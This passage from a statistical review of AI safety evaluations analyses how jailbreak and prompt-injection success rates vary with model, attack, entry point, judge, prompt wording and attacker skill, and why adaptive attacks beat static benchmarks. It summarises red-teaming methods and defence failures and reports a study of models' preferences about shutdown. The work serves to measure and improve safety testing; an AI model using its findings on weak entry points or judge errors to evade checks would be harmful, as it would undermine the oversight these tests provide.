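| Attacks (σ²_a) | 0.013 | 17% |
| Model by attack, with noise (σ²_ma,e) | 0.032 | 42% |

Chance variation over 50 requests can account for less than a tenth of the last component, so nearly all of it is interaction. Using all eight attacks instead of one raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.50 to 0.89 and the index of dependability from 0.41 to 0.85. Even with eight attacks, a model's average ASR has a standard error of 7.5 points as an estimate of its average across all attacks of this kind.

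These figures are very rough because they come from three small models, and the unequal response limits also affect them. The interaction between model and attack rarely changed the order of the models. Vicuna had the highest average and Llama 2 the lowest, and that order held in 22 of the 24 comparisons between two models under one attack. Vicuna is much weaker than the other two, as Inkling and Haiku were in the scaffold studies. Attacks mostly changed the size of the gaps. The gap between Vicuna and Llama 2 was only 2 points under DeepInception and ranged from 4 to 78 points under the other attacks.

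### The same words in a different place

The same attack text can produce different model rankings depending on where the attacker places it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that face malicious instructions from outside sources. The study placed identical instructions either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does, and kept the scaffold, tasks and success criterion the same.

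The average ASR was 37.5% for outputs and 31.5% for descriptions, but some models changed much more, in both directions. Gemini 3 Flash went from 8.8% for outputs to 74.6% for descriptions, and GPT-4.1 went from 54.9% to 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (45%) changed order, close to the half that would be expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Kendall's τ between the rankings is only about 0.10.

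Some of these reversals could be chance, since many pairs of models had similar rates and some combinations had as few as 25 trials. But each model's weaker entry point was fairly consistent across tasks. Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's four task groups to predict which entry point would be riskier for each model in the fourth, and were right 77% of the time (95% interval 60% to 92%). Their logistic regression on the 6,830 attempts also fit much better when it included an interaction between model and entry point.

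In a descriptive breakdown of the variation, the entry point alone accounted for almost none of it. The interaction between entry point and model accounted for much more, and the interaction between the attacker's goal and model for more still. Even a test with one entry point therefore needs many goals, but adding goals would not reveal Gemini 3 Flash's weakness if the test covered only tool outputs.

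The measured effect of a defence also depends on the attack's entry point. On a subset with three models, repeating the user's request to the agent cut the ASR of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the ASR of attacks through descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withheld tools from the agent stopped both kinds of attack, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 65% to 27%.

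### Prompts written by people

Published jailbreaks are programs or templates that an evaluator can run on every model, whereas human red-teamers write their own prompts. Two studies have fitted mixed-effects models to the results of human red-teaming. In the first, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, half with images and half as text-only equivalents. The study ran every prompt on four models, and 17 annotators rated the responses for harm.

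The mixed logistic model has fixed effects for AI model, input type, attack strategy and type of harm, and random effects for prompts (variance 3.67 on the log-odds scale) and participants (variance 0.43). With the usual residual variance of π²/3, prompts account for about 50% of the variance left after the fixed effects, and participants for about 6%.

The participants here are the annotators, so the 6% describes disagreement between them. The analysis has no term for the red-teamers who wrote the prompts. If some red-teamers are much better than others, the 50% includes those differences in skill, along with the difficulty of the request and the strength of the wording. An analyst could estimate their effect separately by adding a random effect for red-teamers, since each wrote about 28 prompts on average.

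A variance of 3.67 between prompts that share a strategy, input type and kind of harm is large. If a typical prompt has a 10% chance of success against some model, a prompt one standard deviation stronger has about a 43% chance, and one that is one standard deviation weaker has less than a 2% chance. The choice of strategy, such as role play or refusal suppression, matters much less. Based on the published estimates, the variance between the six main strategies is only about 0.5, roughly a seventh as large. Sampling one prompt per strategy would therefore cover the range of attacks poorly.

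This prompt variance is a main effect, the counterpart of σ²_t and σ²_a combined, so it affects absolute rates but not rankings. The mixed model includes an interaction between models and input types, but not one between models and individual prompts. GPT-4o had an ASR of 8% with images and 30% with text alone, while Qwen VL Plus had 45% and 32%. The gap between them was therefore 37 points with images and 2 with text alone, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

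In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to four newer models, in English and in a Mexican Spanish translation. The variance between prompts was again large, at about 3.0, roughly twice the variance between the four models (about 1.4, estimated from the published contrasts). The attack success rate changed with language for only some of the models.

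| | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |

Ford and colleagues emphasise that Qwen Omni overtakes Pixtral Large as the most vulnerable model in Spanish. Pixtral's drop of 18.5 points is convincing, but the evidence that Qwen overtakes it is weaker. Nine annotators rated each response, and the mixed model has no term for the response, so it treats the nine ratings as if they came from separate responses. Each rate in the table rests on 726 responses, so chance alone could give the difference between two rates a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, and Qwen leads by only 3.6. The earlier study has the same problem, with about 16 ratings per response.

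Different annotators rated the answers in each language, which may also have contributed to the differences. If the Spanish panel had been uniformly more lenient, all four rates would have been lower in Spanish, but not all of them were. The panel could still have been more lenient about the kinds of answers Pixtral gives.

### Who makes the attempts

Neither mixed model estimates how much attackers differ, but the competitions suggest that they differ a lot. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on these results.

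A contest with 464 participants may provide much less information about attackers than 464 equally active participants would. An overall ASR weights each attacker by the number of attempts they made, so the error variance from the choice of attackers is the variance between attackers multiplied by the sum of their squared shares of the attempts. If, hypothetically, ten people made half of the attempts and the other 454 split the rest equally, the error would be as large as with about 39 equally active attackers.

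Participants also chose which models to attack, so some models could have faced more skilled attackers than others, as with the red teams discussed earlier. Dziemian and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding the models' names and randomising their order. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with the ASR, but the attackers' skill could still have differed between models. Timing can cause a similar problem. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, after participants had practised on the other models for weeks, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its ASR.

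The attacker can also be a language model. Maple and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker in every PAIR attack, so their results don't measure how much a stronger attacking model would raise the rates.

The organisers of the 2025 competition partly separated the effect of the attacker from that of the model. They selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each combination of model and target behaviour, and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. This is the design recommended earlier for nested data, in which attacks tailored to one model are also run on others. As expected, attacks worked best on the models they were developed for. They also transferred readily between models from the same developer. Attacks that had beaten robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, while the reverse was less common.

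With a single query, these attacks made the models violate their rules on between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, and with ten queries most models approached 100%. The attacks had all already succeeded somewhere, so they were a much harder set than the 1.8 million original attempts. An analyst could use the full table of attacks and models to estimate σ²_a and σ²_ma for current attack techniques. The table can't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the task, because each scenario has its own simulated environment, so a study that crosses models, tasks, attacks and scaffolds is still missing.

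## How much variation comes from the judge, the question format and repeated runs?

Every attack success rate (ASR) in the last section depends on a judge's verdicts, and judges make mistakes. These mistakes don't necessarily cancel out over thousands of responses, because a judge may wrongly flag safe answers more often than it misses harmful ones, or make more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

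### How a judge's errors change the ASR

Let α be the true ASR, the rate a perfect judge would report. An actual judge has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it catches, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of safe responses it wrongly flags. Real failures make up a fraction α of the responses, so the ones the judge catches contribute TPR·α to the measured rate. The other 1 − α are safe, and false alarms among them contribute FPR·(1 − α). Therefore

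expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how one judge can make two equally safe systems look different.

| | True ASR | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% |

For system B, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Running more tasks would only make the false 14-point gap more statistically significant.

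False alarms matter most for models whose responses are nearly all safe. If a model's true ASR is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected measured ASR is 5.9%, and about 85% of the flagged responses are false alarms. The problem is worse for attacks that make several attempts at each request and count the request as a success if any attempt succeeds. If the FPR is 1%, errors are independent and each request gets 50 responses, about 40% of the requests that the model never answers harmfully would have at least one false alarm. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends checking the apparent successes of such attacks by hand.

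Judges' error rates do differ between systems in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on about 5.3 million responses. The attack success rates based on the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. The gap varied even among four models built on the same base model, so the choice of judge can change a comparison between them.

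An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true ASR:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with both error rates estimated from a sample of human-labelled responses. For the two systems above, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which both equal 0.50. But it only works if the evaluator estimates the error rates separately for each system. Using the average rates for both (a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23) would give 38% and 62%, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23.

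The correction also needs many labels when failures are rare. If people label 100 safe responses and the judge flags five of them, the estimated FPR has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. With a TPR of 0.90, that alone gives the corrected ASR a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is too large to distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 3%. Reducing the corrected ASR's standard error to half a point would take about 2,600 labelled safe responses.

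*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold in a release rule instead of the score. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, a 5% limit on the true rate corresponds to 9.3% on the judged rate. Ignoring judge error can also make differences appear where none exist. In experiments for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), significance tests on uncorrected judge scores gave too many false positives, while tests that corrected for judge bias kept the false positive rate near the intended 5%.

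### What more judges can fix

Averaging the rates from several judges removes only some of the error. The formula still applies, with the judges' average TPR and average FPR. If one judge flags 5% of safe responses and another flags 15%, a perfectly safe model would get an average score of 10% instead of 0%. Adding more judges of the same kind would make that average more precise but would not remove the 10-point error.

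A majority vote can do better, provided that the judges make mistakes on different responses. Three judges that each flag 10% of safe responses, independently of one another, would together flag only 2.8% by majority. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested whether judges' errors are independent, using pairs of responses with a known preferred answer. They summarise the result as an effective number of judges:

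n_eff = n_j / (1 + (n_j − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were more accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4. Suppose that three judges flag 10% of safe responses each and give identical verdicts, right or wrong, on a random 56% of them. Their errors would then have this correlation, and a majority would flag 6.8% instead of 2.8%.

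However many judges an evaluator adds, n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, just as there is a ceiling on the benefit of adding tasks in a single scaffold. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar limit when nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent votes on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The panel scored only 0.2 points higher than its best member, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. However, the tasks were unrelated to safety.

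Hossain and colleagues also tested the three frontier judges on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safety. The judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Some of the correlation between judges' errors may come from mistakes in the reference answers, since good judges will all be marked wrong on the same question when its reference answer is wrong. Randomly changing up to 10% of the reference answers barely affected the correlation among the ten open-weight judges, but the more accurate frontier judges might be more sensitive to such mistakes.

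Adding dissimilar judges helps more than adding similar ones. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges on the safety data from 2.0 to 3.1 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%. Even this panel needs human labels, because agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they all share.

### Twelve versions of the same instructions

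The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge model. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with twelve different prompts. All twelve used the same definition of harm. Half told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and the others asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

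DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, while GPT-4.1's ranged from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of the variation came from the wording. Averaged over the six models, the rate was 17% with the strictest set of wordings and 8% with the most lenient, even though the sets were meant to be equivalent. Asking for an overall verdict instead of separate assessments raised the rate by only about three percentage points.

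Zhang published all 72 rates, so the earlier analysis of variance for models and attacks can be repeated here with judge prompts in place of attacks.

| Source | Standard deviation, in points | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8.8 | 72% |
| Judge prompts | 4.0 | 15% |
| Model by judge prompt | 3.6 | 12% |

With a single judge prompt, the generalizability coefficient is 0.85 and the index of dependability is 0.72. Leaving out DeepSeek, which had the highest rate under every prompt, lowers the generalizability coefficient only to 0.78. One prompt is therefore adequate for a rough ranking of these models, but much less adequate for estimating a rate, because the choice of prompt alone adds a standard error of 5.4 percentage points and the average rate is only 12%.

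The rankings from different prompts had an average Kendall's τ of 0.89, so two prompts put about 94% of model pairs in the same order. The reversals were concentrated in the middle of the ranking. For example, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places between prompts in 84% of Zhang's bootstrap samples. Sonnet judged its own responses in that comparison, and favouring them could have affected its position.

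Almost all of the disagreement concerned copyright. The harmful-response rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points between prompts, and by at most 5.4 points in any other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they account for about ten points of the twelve-point range in the average over all models. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful is debatable, and the shared definition evidently didn't settle it. This is somewhat reassuring for an evaluator who is mainly worried about weapons or cybercrime, but she should still check how much the wording matters on her own data.

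Zhang also tried three judge models, and the average τ fell to 0.74. Each judge model received different prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording. GLM-5 seemed the strictest judge, but it received all of the wordings that had also made Sonnet strict. The study also had no human labels, so it can measure disagreement but can't identify the best prompt.

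### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Changing the format of a question often means changing the judge too. A program can compare a multiple-choice answer with a key, but someone or something has to interpret a free response. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both formats, both directly and through a simple scaffold that showed the full question to every call. The scaffold made little difference to the overall scores.

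| Benchmark | Items | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models seemed safer in the open-ended format on all three safety benchmarks, by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras scored the multiple-choice answers with a program and the open-ended ones with a language-model judge, so the differences combine the effects of format and scoring. A judge that missed some flattery would raise the open-ended sycophancy score even if the models behaved identically. The judge can't have been lenient on every benchmark, because the MMLU scores fell, but it may still have been lenient on the safety items, since each benchmark had its own grading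 instructions.

The format also affected the ranking. GPT-5.2 resisted flattery best in multiple-choice form, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In open-ended form, Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%. Across the five models, scores in the two formats correlate at 0.71, or 0.45 without Llama 4, the weakest model in both. These correlations are rough because they rest on only 70 questions and four or five models, but chance probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 went from 15 points ahead of Opus to 15 points behind.

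Small formatting details also affect attack results. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices for the text around the user's message, the filter on the attack's characters and the model's numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and removing the system message, which contains standing instructions, lowered it to 47%.

Gringras also shows that a poor judge can change a study's conclusions. An earlier version of his paper detected refusals by searching for particular phrases. When he rescored 11,622 responses with a language-model judge, the two methods agreed only weakly (Cohen's κ of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Four of five exploratory findings would have been different under the keyword method. For example, DeepSeek's score on borderline requests would have appeared to fall by 14.2 points, when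 it rose by 3.6 under the language-model judge. The measured rate at which intermediate calls leaked harmful information would have been 39.3% instead of 4.4%.

The newer judge is probably better, but it has not been proven correct. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with it on about 95% of the responses both scored. GPT-5.2 agreed with it much less (κ of 0.49), but on a small sample skewed toward long responses.

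### Judges and wordings in one design

Zhang's main experiment used many wordings but only one judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* varied the judge, the wording and the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words). It used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and one response to each prompt from each of four models. Three of the 144 responses were lost. Three judges rated the other 141 using five wordings of the instructions, repeating each rating eight times.

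| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Response by judge | 16.7% |
| Wording by judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | Less than 0.5% |
| Repeated ratings | Less than 0.5% |

The three sources that involve the judge account for 73% of the variation, and their share stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was removed. Temperature had a negligible effect.

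The tiny share for wording can be reconciled with Zhang's result. A wording that makes one judge stricter may make another more lenient. These effects cancel out in the main effect of wording and are counted under "wording by judge" instead. Zhang's main experiment had a single judge, so its component for judge prompts includes both the main effect of wording and the effects specific to that judge. The studies also used different wordings and requests, and few other benchmarks contain as many copyright requests as HarmBench.

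A decision study based on these components projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. At the original budget, using fewer responses and more judges would reduce the error by 9%.

These projections are based on three judges, and the confidence intervals in the earlier table show that a variance estimated from three conditions is very imprecise. The projections also apply only to the average score over all four models. The analysis doesn't estimate the interaction between the tested model and the judge, so it can't be used to predict whether more judges would make a ranking of the models more dependable.

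### When the questions define the result

Format matters even more for traits that have no agreed test. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) measured eight models' preferences among 15 outcomes that bear on AI welfare, such as being shut down, losing memories between conversations or doing repetitive work. It used five instruments, each with a different kind of question, and ran each one five times. In one, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it said how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

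Hung measured each model's profile, the order in which it ranks the 15 outcomes. The part of the profile that stays the same across instruments has a variance of 0.0279. The part that changes with the instrument has a variance of 0.1963, which is 87.6% of the two combined. Hung also simulated data with no instrument effect. For those data, noise alone produced a share of 28% on average and never more than 44%.

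With five instruments and five runs, the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ² = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.35

where 0.3279 is the variance between runs. Doubling the number of runs would raise it to 0.38, and doubling the number of instruments to 0.52. A coefficient of 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

That number holds only if new instruments would differ from one another as much as the current five do. Two of the five, a direct choice and a prediction of the same choice, gave profiles that correlated at 0.99, while the profiles from some other pairs were unrelated. Adding close copies of an existing instrument would therefore help very little. The analysis covered only five of the eight models, because the data for Claude, Llama and Hermes were not complete enough. The result for human oversight was far more dependable than the average, with a coefficient of 0.89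 when Hung analysed it alone.

### What repeated runs add

An evaluator needs some repetition to tell an interaction between model and prompt from noise. If model A fails only on one prompt and model B only on another, running each prompt ten times on each model would distinguish lasting weaknesses from noise. Each model would fail ten times on one prompt and never on the other if the weaknesses were lasting, but about five times on each if the differences were pure noise.

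Once the evaluator knows how large the noise is, further runs of the same prompts are a poor use of money. Hung's variance components show this in a comparison of three ways to collect 25 answers per model about each outcome.

| Instruments | Runs of each | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.57 |

With one instrument, even unlimited runs would leave the coefficient at 0.12, because repetition doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the instrument. The same applies to prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* confirmed this on MMLU, where running every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget on a mix of new questions and new wordings.

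Confidence intervals based only on reruns have the same weakness. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for agents that work at a command line, publishes intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. For four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other on the leaderboard, these intervals don't overlap. When *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

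Which step the evaluator repeats also matters. The AILuminate analysis used one response per model and prompt and repeated only the ratings. Noise between repetitions was a large source of variation in individual ratings. It made up a small share of the average score's variance only because the average covered so many ratings. The models could also have given quite different responses on another try, which this design can't measure. Zhang likewise collected one response per request, at a temperature of zero.

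At that setting, a model picks the most probable word at each step, which hides most of the variation users would encounter. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend sampling several responses under realistic conditions. It is usually better to fix temperature at the value used in deployment than to average over it, because temperature can change how often repeated attempts succeed, as in the Llama 2 experiments earlier.

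## Can an average over sampled attacks support claims about the worst case or rare harm?

Extra runs, judges and attacks make an average more precise, but an attacker tries attacks until one works, and invents new ones if none does. If nineteen known attacks always fail and a twentieth always succeeds, the average attack success rate (ASR) is 5%, yet anyone who finds the twentieth can break the model every time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defence's worst-case robustness depends on how it holds up against the strongest possible attacker, who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Generalizability theory can't measure worst-case robustness directly, because a universe score is an average by definition.

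### What the spread implies about the best attack

The theory does estimate how much attacks vary, though, and an evaluator can use that estimate to predict how well the best of them will do. For a single model, the relevant variance is σ²_a + σ²_ma, as it is when attacks are nested in models.

Suppose the log-odds that an attack succeeds against a model are normally distributed across attacks, with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical attack then succeeds 4.7% of the time. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the strongest of 20 randomly sampled attacks would have log-odds of about −3 + 1.87 = −1.13, or a success rate of about 24%. The same calculation works for other numbers of attacks and for a wider spread.

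| Attacks tried | Best attack if the standard deviation is 1 | Best attack if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 24% | 68% |
| 100 | 38% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 97% |

A model can look safer on average and still do worse in the worst case. If a second model has a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical attack succeeds against it 7.6% of the time. That is more often than against the first model, but the best of 20 attacks is expected to reach only 17%. An ordinary generalizability analysis would not show this reversal, because it estimates one interaction variance for all the models together.

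The prediction also depends on how accurate the variance estimate is. With ten attacks, the 95% interval for a variance component runs from about half to 3.3 times the estimate, as an earlier table showed. In the running example, the prediction for the best of 20 attacks therefore ranges from 15% to 60%.

### Rare attacks that the sample misses

Assuming a normal distribution is a more serious problem, because 20 attacks contain almost no information about its tail. Suppose one attack in 200 exploits an unrelated flaw and works 90% of the time. A random sample of 20 attacks has a 90% chance of including no such attack, but an attacker who tried 1,000 would almost certainly find one.

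In real tests, the best attack can succeed far more often than the average one. In Fang and colleagues' comparison of thirty attacks, the average attack on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 9% of the time and the best succeeded 82% of the time. The running example has a similar average (7%), but it predicts a success rate of only about 28% for the best of thirty attacks.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested this kind of extrapolation on older Claude models. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and measured the probability that each query would elicit a specific harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. One method fitted a normal distribution to the whole sample (on a scale related to log-odds). The other extended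 the trend among only the ten queries with the highest probabilities, using a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

The normal forecast was too low 72% of the time, and the tail forecast 34% of the time. The difference was larger when Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a danger threshold that none in the sample had reached. The normal forecast was then typically wrong by a factor of several thousand, and the tail forecast by a factor of six or seven. To predict the worst case, an evaluator should therefore look at the strongest attacks in the sample and not rely on the variance component alone.

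Even the better forecast assumes that later queries come from the same source as the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues point out that real adversaries may adapt to the model, a case their experiments did not cover.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the target responds. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

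*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes an early experiment in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Random sampling of attacks could hardly have predicted this jump. With the running example's mean of −3 and standard deviation of 1, only about one attack in 230,000 would be as strong as the new one. The red team found it by searching for strong attacks rather than drawing them at random.

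The team developed the attacks on some tasks and tested them on others, and the attacks also worked in three other simulated environments. The old score's weakness therefore came from the attacks chosen for it.

More recent studies mostly agree, though the size of the gap varies:

- *Small models with defences.* *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest static and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On one model, the average ASR rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On another, the gap was 11.5 points.
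- *Web agents.* In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptive attacks on one kind of agent raised the ASR from 15.9% to 80.6% against a defence called SnapGuard, but only from 70.4% to 74.1% against another, DeAction. SnapGuard had looked far better and turned out slightly worse.
- *Frontier models.* For *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), static campaigns of 50,000 attempts succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the standard error is only about 0.02 percentage points. Adaptive attacks still succeeded far more often.

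The frontier-model campaigns measured one average with great precision, and it was the wrong average for a claim about determined attackers.

Developers can widen the gap by training a defence on the kind of attacks that the test contains. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added attacks to a model's training data, most of them following two templates. An unseen family of attacks then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. The defended model would presumably have scored well on a test made from the same two templates.

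An adaptive test doesn't find the worst case either. *AutoPI* also reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but withstood one restricted to a single technique in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't explore it fully. *AutoDojo* (2026) sometimes found a lower ASR with its adaptive attacker than with a static attack, partly because its rules required a newly written attack even when an old one worked better. In a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human red-teamers collectively succeeded every time, though there were over 500 of them and they may have had many more attempts. The highest ASR any test finds is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

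In the 2026 competition described earlier, no model's ASR was above 8.5%, but CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants found at least one successful attack on every model. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of participants running out of ideas. However, the attackers had advantages that real attackers often lack, such as seeing the agent's earlier conversation and knowing exactly which action to trigger.

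### What a clean result says about rare harm

Some harms can occur without an attacker, but so rarely that a test may never produce one. Kaur calculates how much an evaluator's beliefs should change after a test produces no harmful responses.

Suppose a model is either unsafe, with a harm rate of p_u per prompt, or safe, with a lower rate of p_s. If prompts are independent, the unsafe model gets through one prompt without harm with probability 1 − p_u, and through n prompts with probability (1 − p_u)^n. For the safe model, the probability is (1 − p_s)^n. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

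likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

By Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies her earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them.

If the unsafe rate is 1% and safety work would have halved it, 138 prompts with no harmful response give a likelihood ratio of (0.99/0.995)^138 = 0.50, which halves the odds that the model is the unsafe one. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, even 520 such prompts, the size of AdvBench, give a ratio of only 0.77. An evaluator who started at even odds would still see a 44% chance that the model is the unsafe one, because a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing nothing harmful in 520 prompts.

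When harm is rare, the required number of prompts is inversely proportional to its rate. These are Kaur's figures for a safe rate that is half the unsafe one:

| Shift in the odds towards safety | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

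The shift in odds a regulator needs depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If she starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, she needs the hundredfold shift. A benchmark of ordinary size can provide it for a harm that occurs once in a hundred prompts, but for a harm that occurs once in 100,000, she would need almost a million prompts with no harmful response.

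The choice of safe rate affects these numbers less than the rarity of the harm does. Comparing the unsafe model with one that never causes harm, instead of one with half the rate, would roughly halve the required prompts. A twofold shift at a rate of 0.1% would then take 693 prompts.

Kaur also uses the ratio to argue that benchmarks are not worthless. If the unsafe model's harm rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds almost fourteenfold towards the safe model. Even one harmful response would favour the safe model by about seven to one, because the unsafe model should have produced about five. At a rate of 0.1%, one harmful response favours the unsafe model, and is stronger evidence than a clean result would have been.

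A test with no failures also puts an upper limit on the harm rate, without any comparison model. If a model fails on none of 520 independent prompts, its harm rate is below 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. That limit may be low enough for rude answers, but it is hardly low enough for help with a biological weapon.

### Estimating rates too low to observe directly

Evaluators can estimate lower rates of harm by making the harm more common in the test and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with importance sampling, which draws responses from a second model that produces harmful responses more often. Each harmful response is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. If those probabilities are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, each occurrence counts as one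 ten-thousandth of a failure.

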